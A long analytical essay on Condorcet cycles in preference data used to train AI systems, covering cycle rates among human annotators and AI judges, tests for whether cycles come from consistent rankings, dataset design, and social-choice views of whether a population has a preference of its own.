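| Sushi | 5 | 4 | 10.7% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 5 | 4 | 14.6% |
| Random rankings | 5 | 4 | 21.1% |
| German politicians | 930 on average | 3 | 0.113% |
| Films (Netflix) | more than 350 | 3 | 0.041–0.056% |

A set of four items contains four triples, and when the set has a cycle, one or two of those triples are cyclic. The MovieLens figure therefore implies that at least 3.7 percent of triples cycle, which is at least roughly seventy times the Netflix rate. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the datasets and from noise in breaking the many ties that a five-point rating scale leaves. But people's taste in films is unlikely to be that much more cyclic on one website than on another, so the size of the panel probably explains most of the gap.

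If so, the designers' cycle rate of 11.7 percent probably overstates how often the pooled judgments of a large population of designers would cycle. The designers split three to two on 46.6 percent of the pairs they judged, so one designer's change of mind would have reversed the majority on any of those pairs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking, obscured by individual noise, and that the low cycle rates rule out factions. But low cycle rates don't rule out all factions, because two camps with opposite rankings never produce a cycle.

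### Cycles in AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models in place of human annotators, and more measurements of cycles exist for these AI judges than for people. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, asked leading models to compare every pair among four responses to a prompt. The share of prompts that produced a cycle ranged from 5.0 percent for GPT-5.2 to 8.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper attributes these cycles mainly to random error and proposes topological consensus rewards, which discard the judgments most likely to have caused them.

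These percentages are similar to the designers', but they count contradictions within one judge's answers, whereas a Condorcet cycle can arise among people who never contradict themselves. The rates expected by chance also differ. A judge that flips a coin for each of the six pairs has 64 possible sets of answers, and only 24 of them match a ranking, so it produces a cycle 62.5 percent of the time. The pooled judgments of five people with random rankings cycle 21.1 percent of the time. An AI judge that cycles 8 percent of the time is therefore far from random, while a human panel that cycles 15 percent of the time may be fairly close to random.

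Figures for AI judges are not always comparable with each other either. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96 percent non-transitivity for the model Qwen2.5-Max, which is the share of responses that belong to some loop of judgments. A loop may include ties, and Yu and colleagues record a tie whenever the judge changes its verdict after the two responses swap places. If A beats B and both tie with C, all three responses count as non-transitive.

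The rate also depends on the model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied the choices of 20 models and found fewer cycles in more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67 in a test based on Quora questions. Part of this difference arose because weaker models tended to favor whichever option was in a particular position. None of these results gives a rate for human populations.

### Why most comparison datasets cannot settle the question

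Observing a Condorcet cycle requires several people's judgments on each of the three pairs in a set of three responses. Most preference datasets lack both the people and the pairs. As Xiao and colleagues note, usually at most one person labels each comparison, so the data contain no majorities. Many datasets also have only two responses per prompt, too few to form a cycle.

Collecting many labels per pair is not enough to test for cycles. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) had 100 annotators judge each of 400 pairs of answers, far more per pair than usual. But every pair set an AI answer against the real answer from an online platform. The annotators never compared two AI answers with each other, so the data cannot contain a complete triple.

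Some developers also remove evidence of cycles from their datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes cycles as typical of near ties, subjective tasks and conflicting groups of annotators. Its pipeline searches for such inconsistent regions and corrects or down-weights labels that both create cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. A dataset cleaned this way would show fewer cycles than its annotators produced. Dong and colleagues' work on representations showed that the number of cycles found also depends on which responses an analyst treats as the same.

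Even where complete triples exist, sampling error can create cycles. Suppose 52 percent of a population prefers a to b. A random panel of five will show a majority for b 46 percent of the time, and a panel of 101 will still do so 34 percent of the time. Reducing the error rate to 5 percent takes about 1,700 people. If a triple has several contests this close, the panel's majorities can easily cycle when the population's do not. *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) similarly points out that a cycle on election day may be absent from the larger population of votes that people might have cast.

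Apparent cycles are more common when different annotators judge each pair. If the population is evenly split on all three pairs in a triple, each observed majority is equally likely to go either way, independently of the other two. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will appear cyclic, however many labels the developer buys. If the same annotators judge all three pairs, and their rankings are random but consistent, the share stays below 9 percent.

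Small panels can also miss real cycles. In the even cycle, five randomly chosen annotators show the cycle only if no group supplies more than two of them, which happens 37 percent of the time. Most panels of five would therefore produce an orderly ranking even though the population has the strongest possible three-way cycle. A panel of 101 would show the cycle more than 99 percent of the time.

### What a better dataset would contain

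A dataset would need at least four responses to each prompt, with the same annotators judging every pair, to measure how often the population's pooled judgments cycle. It would also need about 300 annotators per prompt, drawn at random from that population, to identify a 55 percent majority correctly 96 percent of the time. Analysts should report closer contests as uncertain instead of counting them as evidence for or against a cycle.

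The records should identify each annotator by a code, so that analysts can separate cycles within one person's answers from cycles that arise from pooling consistent people's answers. Some annotators should judge the same pairs twice, to show how often they change their minds. The prompts should include factual and contested questions, and the responses should come from the kind of system that developers train. The publishers should release every label, including any that look inconsistent. Analysts could then resample the annotators, as Barbaro and Kurella did with voters, and report both the share of cyclic triples and the share of prompts without a Condorcet winner.

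Such a dataset would be expensive but feasible. Four responses make six pairs, so 300 annotators judging every pair would give 1,800 judgments per prompt. *Too Good to Be Real?* collected 40,000 preference judgments, which would have been enough for 22 prompts.

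## What a cycle reveals about the people behind it

Even a perfectly measured cycle could come from several kinds of people: consistent people who disagree with each other, people whose own answers form a cycle, people who judged different pairs under different conditions, or people who made up an answer on the spot. Adding up the three win probabilities can rule out some of these explanations.

### The sum test

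Consider three statements: a is better than b, b is better than c, and c is better than a. Nobody with a ranking can accept all three, because together they form a circle. Nobody with a ranking can reject all three either, because the rejections form a circle in the other direction. Every ranking therefore makes one or two of the statements true. The sum of the win probabilities is the average number of statements that people accept, so if everybody has a ranking,

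1 ≤ p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 2.

The shares in the even cycle sum to 2, so if the cycle comes from people with rankings, each of them accepts exactly two of the statements. Only the rankings abc, bca and cab do that. Of these three, only abc rejects "c is better than a". A third of the population rejects that statement, so a third of the population holds the ranking abc. By the same reasoning, a third holds bca and a third holds cab, and no other mixture of rankings produces the even cycle.

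Most cycles allow a wider range of group sizes. In the uneven cycle, p(a,b) = 0.60, p(b,c) = 0.75 and p(c,a) = 0.55, which sum to 1.90. If everybody has a ranking, 90 percent of people accept two of the three statements and 10 percent accept one. The abc group must then be between 35 and 45 percent of the population, the bca group between 30 and 40 percent, and the cab group between 15 and 25 percent. The exact sizes depend on how the remaining 10 percent divide among the rankings cba, acb and bac.

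If all three win probabilities are 0.8, they sum to 2.4, which no mixture of rankings can produce. If the same annotators judged all three pairs, at least 40 percent of them must have given circular answers, because a person with a ranking accepts at most two of the three statements and a person who cycles this way accepts all three. The other possible explanations are that the annotators judged the pairs in different contexts or that different annotators judged each pair. Occasional slips cannot explain the excess if everyone misjudges a given pair at the same rate and that rate is below one half. Such slips pull the pair's win probability toward 1/2, so without them all three values would have been higher than 0.8.

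A set of win probabilities can also fail the test without containing a Condorcet cycle. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and C over A 30 percent of the time. The majorities follow the order A, B, C, but the three probabilities sum to 2.1. Someone who always chose according to some ranking would pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. Slips could produce these numbers if the person always ranks A, B, C but finds A and C unusually hard to compare.

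Passing the test proves much less than failing it. For three responses, any set of win probabilities that passes can come from some mixture of rankings, but it can also come from other populations. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and the other third have the opposite preference in each pair. The win probabilities of a over b, b over c and c over a are then all 2/3, as in the even cycle, although no annotator has a ranking.

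### Context that nobody recorded

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) writes the value of response a in hidden context z as u(a,z). Then p(a,b) is the share of contexts in which u(a,z) is higher than u(b,z), with ties split equally. Within any one context, these values rank the responses, so a cycle can appear only after averaging over contexts.

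Regenwetter and colleagues give an example that matches the even cycle. A student meets an advisor three times a week and each time offers a choice of two places. Over 30 offers of each pair, the advisor picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. These choices form a cycle because the advisor always picks the closer place and starts from a different location each day. The advisor teaches beside the alumni center on Mondays, beside the library on Wednesdays, and across the street from the coffee shop on Fridays. Once the student records the day, each day's choices follow a ranking by distance and contain no cycle.

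A cycle can also arise when annotators interpret their instructions differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If these three readings happened to produce the rankings abc, bca and cab for the bakery responses, the pooled comparisons would form the even cycle even if the annotators didn't disagree about what to tell the user, and clearer instructions would remove it.

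The definition of hidden context is broad enough to include the annotator's identity and even random error. Recording who made each judgment will therefore remove any cycle that comes from people with fixed rankings, including people who understand the question in the same way but disagree about values. However, an annotator's name explains little compared with a record of the day, the instructions or the user's purpose, which a system can use to decide which response fits the case.

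Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried to detect context that nobody had recorded. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of one number. They tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The model's input did not include which standard the annotators had used. They measured r², the proportion of the variation in scores that the responses account for. In the version that fits a mean and a variance for each response, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined.

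A low r² can indicate that the method is missing a variable, but it does not identify that variable or reveal a cycle. In the mean-and-variance version, the response with the higher mean always wins a majority of the predicted comparisons, so the predicted majorities cannot cycle.

Comparisons can fail to show how much people care, however many a developer collects. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Information about a grant for low-income students slightly annoys this majority and matters enormously to the minority, but each person's comparison counts equally. They prove that no method can always use such comparisons to rank the options by average benefit, even with unlimited data. In the even cycle, the comparisons likewise do not show whether one of the three groups cares ten times as much as the others.

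### Several standards in one person

A person can also contain the kind of disagreement that usually divides a group. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), Kenneth May described an experiment in which 62 college students compared three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The partners differed in intelligence, looks and money:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Money |
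|---|---|---|---|
| x | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

The partners rank x, y, z on intelligence, y, z, x on looks, and z, x, y on money. These are the three rankings of the even cycle, with criteria in place of groups of annotators. A student who always chooses the partner who is better on two of the three criteria will prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

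The students preferred x to y by 39 to 23, y to z by 57 to 5, and z to x by 33 to 29, so their majorities formed a cycle. The three winning shares sum to 129/62, or about 2.08, so at least five students must have given circular answers. Seventeen did, which shows how far the sum test can understate the number. The group's cycle also depended on those 17. Among the other 45 students, y beats x by 23 to 22, y beats z by 40 to 5, and x beats z by 29 to 16, so the majorities rank y first, x second and z third.

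Careful people can also give circular answers of this kind. Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* gives the example of someone comparing three universities by research, teaching and outside impact. The person's preferences cycle because they treat the criteria as equally important and, for each pair, prefer the university that is better on most of them. Someone who cared mainly about research would have a ranking. An annotator who weighs accuracy, tone and brevity equally could cycle over AI responses in the same way. Recording the annotator's identity would not remove this cycle, but asking for a separate judgment on each criterion would reveal the three rankings that produce it.

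### Whether individuals really cycle

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether individuals' circular choices reflect circular preferences. The best-known evidence comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments with gambles. The first gamble paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each of the next four paid 25 cents less than the one before but raised the probability of winning by 1/24, ending at $4.00 with probability 11/24. Participants saw each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other questions in between. Some tended to choose the higher payoff between neighboring gambles but the better odds between the first and last.

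Tversky counted a participant as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter and colleagues object that this treats one person's choices on different occasions like votes, and that majorities can cycle over occasions just as they can over people. By Tversky's standard, the advisor who always chose the closest meeting place has intransitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues instead propose the sum test, which psychologists call the triangle inequality and which allows a person's ranking to change over time. When they applied it to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies of people and animals, violations were about as common as chance would produce in a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

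This reanalysis undermines the old evidence for cyclic individuals, but it doesn't show that individuals have rankings. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objects that the new statistical tests assume a person's repeated answers are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, which several experiments contradict. He also points out that a population can pass the test when most of its members cycle. In his example, a third of people have the ranking XYZ, a third prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and a third have the reverse of those three preferences. The majority ranking is then XYZ, and the sum is 5/3, which is inside the permitted range.

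Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that each person has one true set of answers to the three questions, which may be a ranking or a circle, and that each question has its own rate of random error. The experimenter asks every question twice. If every error rate is 10 percent, a person whose true answers form a circle will give that circle both times with probability 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. A person whose true ranking differs from the circle in one answer will give it both times only by making the same mistake twice and no others, with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.1², or less than 1 percent. A repeated circle is therefore much stronger evidence of a true circle than a single one is.

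*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) reports an experiment using gambles that might induce cycles. In one set of three, each gamble had three equally likely prizes: X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. X is likely to beat Y, Y is likely to beat Z, and Z is likely to beat X, so a person who chose the most probable winner would cycle in that direction. But the participants tended to cycle in the opposite direction, preferring Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Of 100 people, 26 had this cycle of preferences in both rounds, and nobody chose the more probable winner in all three pairs in both rounds.

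The model estimates that 51 percent of participants truly held the opposite circle for this set, compared with 34 and 38 percent for two other sets and an average of 18 percent over all eleven. The 51 percent figure deserves caution because the model fits this set badly and assigns another 37 percent of people to the predicted circle, even though no participant repeated it. The model also assumes that true preferences stayed the same between the two rounds, but participants had to rank the three gambles in between, which may have changed their preferences.

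Birnbaum's counts suggest that the ranking task changed people's answers. In the first round, 77 of 100 people preferred Y to X, 75 preferred Z to Y and 85 preferred X to Z. These shares sum to 2.37, but the sum could be at most 2 if everyone had a ranking. The excess is far larger than sampling error would explain, although this set had the strongest evidence of cycling of the eleven. At least 37 people must have given circular answers, and 59 did. In the second round, the same three shares sum to only 1.75, well within the limit. Yet 57 people still gave circular answers, 39 in the original direction and 18 in the other. Anyone who saw only the second round's win probabilities could wrongly conclude that these participants had rankings.

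Response times also provide evidence, because people generally decide faster and more consistently when they have a strong preference. If someone usually chooses x over y, the reason could be a preference for x or an error that tends to favor x, and the frequency of the choice does not distinguish between them. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) combines frequencies with response times to infer which option a person prefers, without assuming that errors are equally likely in both directions. The paper applies this method to two existing experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries. Where the method revealed a preference for every pair in a loop of lotteries, the preferences were circular in 19 percent of loops in one experiment and 14 percent in the other.

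According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, no mixture of rankings can explain these cases, whatever the form of the random errors. The most common pattern resembled the one in Tversky's experiments. People repeatedly accepted slightly less money for slightly better odds, then gave up much better odds for a much larger prize, which returned them to the option they had started with.

Some individuals therefore have cyclic preferences, at least over lotteries. It is less clear that annotators have them over AI responses. Such lotteries are designed to make people trade off two numbers in small steps, and the professional designers who compared AI-generated images for Zhu and colleagues never contradicted themselves. But they were experts comparing only four images at a time, so ordinary annotators judging long answers may well be less consistent.

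### Answers without a settled preference

Every explanation so far depends on annotators having preferences of some kind. Ghafouri and colleagues question this assumption, which underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard practice of training a system on people's judgments. They draw on a long tradition of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion and answered only because someone had asked.

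One classification divides annotators' responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for instance when an annotator misreads a question. A genuine preference should stay stable over time and when the question is reworded.

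To look for these types, Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores that the same annotator had given to identical or very similar material in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 20 percent of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36 percent were. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a routine greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another.

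They then classified the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt, response and model were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. Because these cases were chosen for their inconsistency, the result doesn't imply that 57 percent of all annotations are non-attitudes. The classification also relies on judgments about content, such as whether a greeting gives anyone a reason for a preference.

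Inconsistent scores also don't necessarily mean inconsistent preferences. An annotator who becomes stricter between two sessions may lower every score by 20 points and still prefer the same responses. But inconsistency did affect the overall verdicts in PluriHarms. The less consistent annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on average, and excluding them reversed the majority's classification of 18.6 percent of prompts.

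Annotators without preferences are a poor explanation for a strong cycle. If they choose at random, they pull every win probability toward 1/2, so the remaining annotators must favor the cycle more strongly than the pooled comparisons do. Suppose 10 percent of the annotators in the even cycle flip coins. The others must then have win probabilities of about 0.685, which sum to 2.06. People with rankings can produce a sum of at most 2, so some of the others must cycle individually. The even cycle can therefore come from people with rankings only if nobody flips coins, while the uneven cycle can even if up to 20 percent do.

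Constructed preferences are a more plausible source of cycles, because the considerations that stand out can change from one pair to the next. Annotators may notice that one answer commits to a view when they compare the firm no with the balanced answer about the bakery, but notice the difference in kindness when they compare the firm no with encouragement. Each choice reflects something they care about, but they have no ranking of the three answers until somebody asks for one. The gambling experiment is consistent with this, since far fewer people made the original cyclic choices after they had ranked the gambles.

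Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking for these problems by repeating some items and rewording others. These checks will miss an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because that annotator answers consistently but is answering a different question from the other annotators.

### Inferring a mixture from pooled comparisons

Even if a developer never recorded who made each judgment, a statistical model can try to divide the pooled comparisons into several consistent points of view. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, do this with a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Each component k has its own score for every option, a weight πₖ, and a probability αₖ of choosing at random. The predicted win probability is

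p(i,j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(rₖ(i) − rₖ(j))],

where rₖ(i) is the score of option i in component k. Each component with αₖ below 1 puts the options in an order, but their weighted average can cycle.

Chawla and colleagues mainly studied the choices of AI models, but they also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. They found three components. The largest accounted for 59 percent of the comparisons and tended to spare children and pregnant women. The second, with 26 percent, instead spared law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women. The third, with 15 percent, had no clear interpretation. The effective number of components, which accounts for their unequal weights, was 2.57.

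A single score would have hidden this division. One component was enough to describe the choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B, one of the models in the study, and it resembled the largest human component. A developer who saw only the single score might have missed that the model's choices reflected little or nothing of the view behind a quarter of the human comparisons.

The percentages, though, are shares of comparisons, not of people. The mixture draws a component anew for each comparison, so it fits equally well if 59 percent of people always protect the vulnerable or if every person does so 59 percent of the time. Several components also don't always mean several sets of values. When Chawla and colleagues asked seven AI models which of two US cities had more people, fitting the answers took more than one component for four of the models. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two components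 and forty-first in the largest one. This reflects confusion about a fact, which can occur in human annotators too. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could look like multiple components and that nobody has independently validated the ones they found.

The mixture usually predicts unseen comparisons made by AI models better than a single Bradley–Terry model does, which is good evidence that one score is not enough. It is weaker evidence about who holds which view, because the pooled win probabilities do not determine that.

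### One comparison per annotator, or two

The even cycle shows how much a single comparison per annotator leaves open. At least four different populations produce it:

| Population | Prefer both a to b and b to c | Circular answers if asked all three questions on one day | Same answer to the same question on another day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal groups with fixed rankings | 33% | 0% | 100% |
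| Two thirds hold one circle, one third the opposite circle | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone answers each question at random, with two-to-one odds | 44% | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone switches at random among the three rankings from day to day | 33% | 0% | 56% |

If each annotator answers only one question, the data contain the three win probabilities and nothing else, so all four populations look identical.

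If everybody has a ranking, two answers per person are enough to work out how common each ranking is, even though no annotator judges all three pairs. Suppose each annotator judges two of the pairs on the same day. Only the abc group will prefer both a to b and b to c, so the share of people who give those two answers is the size of the abc group. Five similar combinations give the sizes of the other five groups.

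The same data show whether individual people have circular preferences. Someone with circular preferences fits three of the six combinations, while someone with a ranking fits only one. If some people cycle, the six estimated group sizes therefore add up to more than 100 percent, and half the excess is the share of people who cycle. The sizes add up to 300 percent for the population in the table where everybody cycles, and to 167 percent for the one that answers at random, which correctly implies that a third of that population would give circular answers. In general, finding out how many people cycle in each direction requires a third answer from each person.

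This calculation assumes that the developer assigns pairs at random and that the first answer does not influence the second. The second assumption may fail if annotators try to appear consistent. The calculation also cannot distinguish fixed rankings from rankings that change daily. To do that, the developer needs to use the second question to repeat the same pair on another day. People with fixed rankings will repeat their answer, while people who switch among the three rankings will repeat it only 56 percent of the time.

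With more than three responses, two answers per person no longer determine every ranking without further assumptions. Halpern and colleagues report that two answers are enough, under mild conditions, when each annotator's taste is a weighting of known features of the responses. They also describe a result that, under certain conditions, asking people to choose the best of three responses can reveal almost everything about the population. They suggest that response times could show how strongly annotators feel.

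Collecting two answers per person doesn't have to require more labels. A developer who can afford 10,000 comparisons can buy one from each of 10,000 annotators or two from each of 5,000. Only the second dataset, which links each person's answers, can show whether the people behind a cycle have rankings of their own.

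## Whether a population has a preference of its own

Suppose a developer links each annotator's answers and finds that three equal groups with fixed rankings produce the even cycle. The developer then knows how every annotator ranks the bakery responses, but not what the population prefers, or whether it prefers anything. Scholars of voting have defended four views. One is that a group prefers whatever its majorities prefer. Another is that only individuals have preferences, so the group has none. A third is that votes are evidence about which ranking is correct. The fourth is that a group acquires a preference only by adopting a procedure for forming one.

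Developers who fit a reward model sidestep the question by treating the population as one person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, explain that the designers of RLHF had in mind a single, perhaps representative, user whose noisy choices reflect one underlying utility function (a measure of how good each response is for that user). When many people supply the comparisons, the fitted utility function is that of what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical" user, the one person whose tastes would best explain everybody's choices. In the even cycle, this user is indifferent among the three responses when the pool contains them equally, but ranks them abc, as the cautious group does, when the balanced response is oversampled.

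### The majority relation as the will of the group

For two options, it is hard to improve on the idea that a group prefers whatever most of its members prefer. Kenneth May, who ran the experiment on marriage partners, proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, always gives a result (possibly a tie), and lets one person's change of mind break a tie.

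A society's preference can cycle once there are three options. Schwartz (2018) notes in *Social Rationality* that a society whose preference cycles cannot make a most preferred choice. On this view, the population in the even cycle has three definite preferences, but they do not form a coherent will.

Riker based his 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism* on such cases. He used "populism" to mean the view that policy should be whatever the people, as a body, want. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham, 2013) quotes his conclusion that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". In a cycle, something other than the voters' preferences must decide the outcome. If the annotators voted on a against b and then on the winner against c, c would win. If they started with b against c, a would win, and if they started with c against a,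 b would win, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the response. Riker added that people can vote strategically and that different voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. He concluded that nobody can infer the people's will from a result, and that elections are useful only because they let voters remove officials.

Ingham shows that the argument does not depend on anyone manipulating the vote. Suppose respecting the popular will requires only that we not choose x when an overwhelming majority thinks it a serious mistake to choose x while y is available. Even this weak requirement can be impossible to meet, because when there are at least as many options as people, every option can have an alternative that all but one person prefers. The pooled judgments of ten annotators on ten responses can form a loop in which nine of the ten object to whichever response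 the system gives.

In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) replied that cycles, strategic voting and control of the agenda are too rare, too harmless or too easily remedied to matter. The low rates of cycling in surveys of elections support him, but Ingham objects that these surveys cover only short lists of options. When options vary continuously along two or more dimensions and people like compromises, a Condorcet winner almost never exists. When one does exist, an arbitrarily small change in people's preferences can remove it.

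Majority judgments of AI responses can cycle when the responses divide a fixed length among several topics. For example, an answer might cover the risks, finances and rewards of opening a bakery, while three equal groups of annotators each want more about a different one of these topics. Whatever the division, someone can shorten one topic and lengthen the other two, and two thirds of the annotators will prefer the result. Dividing a dollar among three people by majority vote has the same structure. Mackie (2009) argues in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* that, with realistic preferences, such cycles mostly involve similar options near the center of opinion. If so, a cycle among slightly different divisions of the answer would do little harm. A cycle among the firm no, the balanced answer and the encouragement could matter more, because those answers differ substantially.

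Mackie also has a reply that does not depend on how rare cycles are. Suppose 49 people rank yzx, 49 rank zxy, and one ranks xyz. Majorities prefer x to y by 50 to 49, y to z by 50 to 49, and z to x by 98 to 1. Anyone who says that the cycle makes the three options equally good for the group must accept that x is as good for it as z, although 98 of the 99 people prefer z. Borda counting gives z 147 points, y 99 and x 51. Mackie therefore holds that the group does have a preference, and that the fault lies in counting votes only by pairs.

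Mackie also cites experiments by Todd Davies and colleagues, who showed people sets of rankings and asked which option the group should choose. Almost all the participants let opinions about a third option affect the choice between two others, as Borda counting does. But his reply doesn't fully answer Riker's point that different rules give different results. If we instead look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments, yzx and zxy tie, so either y or z could come first. The two methods agree only that z is better than x.

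Borda counting makes the even cycle a three-way tie. Mackie notes this for the same pattern with three voters, and he considers a tie the right description. A symmetry argument supports him. If we rename a as b, b as c, and c as a, the three groups exchange rankings and the population stays the same, so no rule that treats all annotators alike and all responses alike can put one response ahead.

But this tie differs from ordinary indifference. Suppose someone corrects a typing error in response a, and everyone likes the corrected version slightly better but changes no other preference. A person who was indifferent among the three responses would now choose the corrected version, but two thirds of the population would still prefer c to it.

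The mythical user is indifferent among the three options in the ordinary sense, so it misdescribes the majorities, each of which prefers one option to another. In Riker's view, this user would not represent anything. Mackie could accept the user's three-way tie as correct, but not the ranking abc produced by oversampling b.

### Only individuals have preferences

Buchanan rejected the idea that a group should have coherent preferences. He wrote in 1954 that voting and the market rest on a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…*, 2017). In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) start from the premise that only individuals choose. They treat a group decision as the result of applying a rule people have agreed on to their separate choices, and they see no reason why such results should show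 any order. Similarly, nobody considers a sports league irrational when team A beats team B, B beats C, and C beats A.

This view fits the even cycle well. Three consistent rankings explain every number in it, and the paradox appears only if we assume a collective mind and expect it to be consistent. On this account, the question "What does the population prefer?" has no answer, and that isn't a defect in the population.

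Buchanan and Tullock accept that an analyst can call a group's action rational when it serves goals that the members share. Annotators who all want the correct date of a battle share such a goal. The three groups in the bakery example may not share one. Buchanan and Tullock say this approach offers little guidance when people want different things.

The main objection is that one can want consistent outcomes without believing in a collective mind. A committee might insist that its decision not depend on the order in which the chair calls the votes, simply because it would be unfair for the chair to have that influence. Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, says Buchanan's critique misrepresents Arrow. He points out that Arrow's theorem concerns what a method of combining preferences can produce, and that Arrow explicitly applied it to markets as well as to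 voting.

A narrower version of Buchanan's position still holds despite this objection. A developer who trains with a single score needs an ordering, but that need comes from the training method and is not evidence that the annotators collectively have an ordering.

Buchanan and Tullock also warn against reading a collective result as information about any particular person, including the average or representative one. Taking the mythical user for a typical annotator makes this mistake. They also hold that a group decision comes from rules its members have agreed on, which raises a question about the authority of the mythical user's ranking. Annotators agree to compare responses, but not normally to a particular loss function or candidate pool, so even someone who accepts collective decisions has little reason to regard the ranking as one.

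### Votes as evidence of a correct ranking

Condorcet often treated voting as a way of finding the truth. Suppose one ranking is correct and each judgment about a pair is right with the same probability s, which is greater than 1/2, independently of all the others. If N judgments include D that contradict a given ranking, then the probability of getting those judgments, if that ranking is the correct one, is

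sᴺ⁻ᴰ(1 − s)ᴰ = sᴺ × ((1 − s)/s)ᴰ.

Because (1 − s)/s is less than 1, the probability falls as D rises. The ranking that makes the votes most probable is therefore the one that overrules the fewest judgments, whatever the exact value of s. H. Peyton Young developed this reading of Condorcet in 1988, and the ranking is now called the Kemeny or Young–Kemeny ranking.

The table applies the rule to 300 annotators who each judge all three pairs, which makes 900 judgments.

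| Ranking | Judgments overruled in the even cycle | Judgments overruled in the uneven cycle |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 400 | 360 |
| bca | 400 | 390 |
| cab | 400 | 480 |
| bac | 500 | 420 |
| acb | 500 | 510 |
| cba | 500 | 540 |

In the even cycle, the three groups' rankings tie. On this view, one of the groups may well be right, but we can't tell which from the votes, and adding more annotators in the same proportions would not help. In the uneven cycle, abc is the most likely ranking. It agrees with 540 of the 900 judgments, which suggests s is about 0.6. At that value, the votes are about 190,000 times as probable if abc is correct as if bca is.

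That confidence depends on assumptions that the same votes contradict. If abc were correct and each judgment had a 60 percent chance of being right, about 180 of the 300 annotators should prefer a to c. Only 135 do, and a count that low would occur by chance less than once in a million. In the even cycle, independent errors explain the linked rankings just as poorly. If abc were correct, each of the 200 annotators in the other two groups would have misjudged exactly two of the three pairs, and the same two as everyone else in their group.

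More generally, if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong about each pair, and the judges err independently, the majority on each pair becomes almost certain to be right as the number of judges grows (Condorcet's jury theorem). Correct majorities cannot cycle, so a cycle that persists in a large population shows that at least one assumption is false. Most people may be wrong about some pair, their errors may not be independent, or there may be no correct ranking.

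If there is no correct ranking, no judgment is right or wrong, and the probability s refers to nothing. We can still count overruled judgments, but the count no longer measures how likely a ranking is to be true. According to Mackie, Young held that the Kemeny ranking and Borda counting are also excellent compromises when truth is not at stake. Justifying them as compromises is different from justifying them as ways to find the truth, and needs a separate defense.

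A minority is also in a different position when annotators disagree about what they prefer rather than about facts. An annotator who misremembers the date of a battle presumably wants the correct date to win, but one who would rather hear encouragement has made no mistake, and a system that ignores this preference leaves that person less satisfied. Mackie argues that even where there is a truth to find, we value democratic voting rules mainly because they give free and equal people equal weight when they reasonably disagree.

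The mythical user makes most sense on Condorcet's view, which treats votes as judgments of a fact, subject to error. The Bradley–Terry model also treats judgments this way, except that errors are more common when two responses are close in quality. If the annotators are all judging the same fact, the mythical user is a reasonable estimate of what a reliable judge would say.

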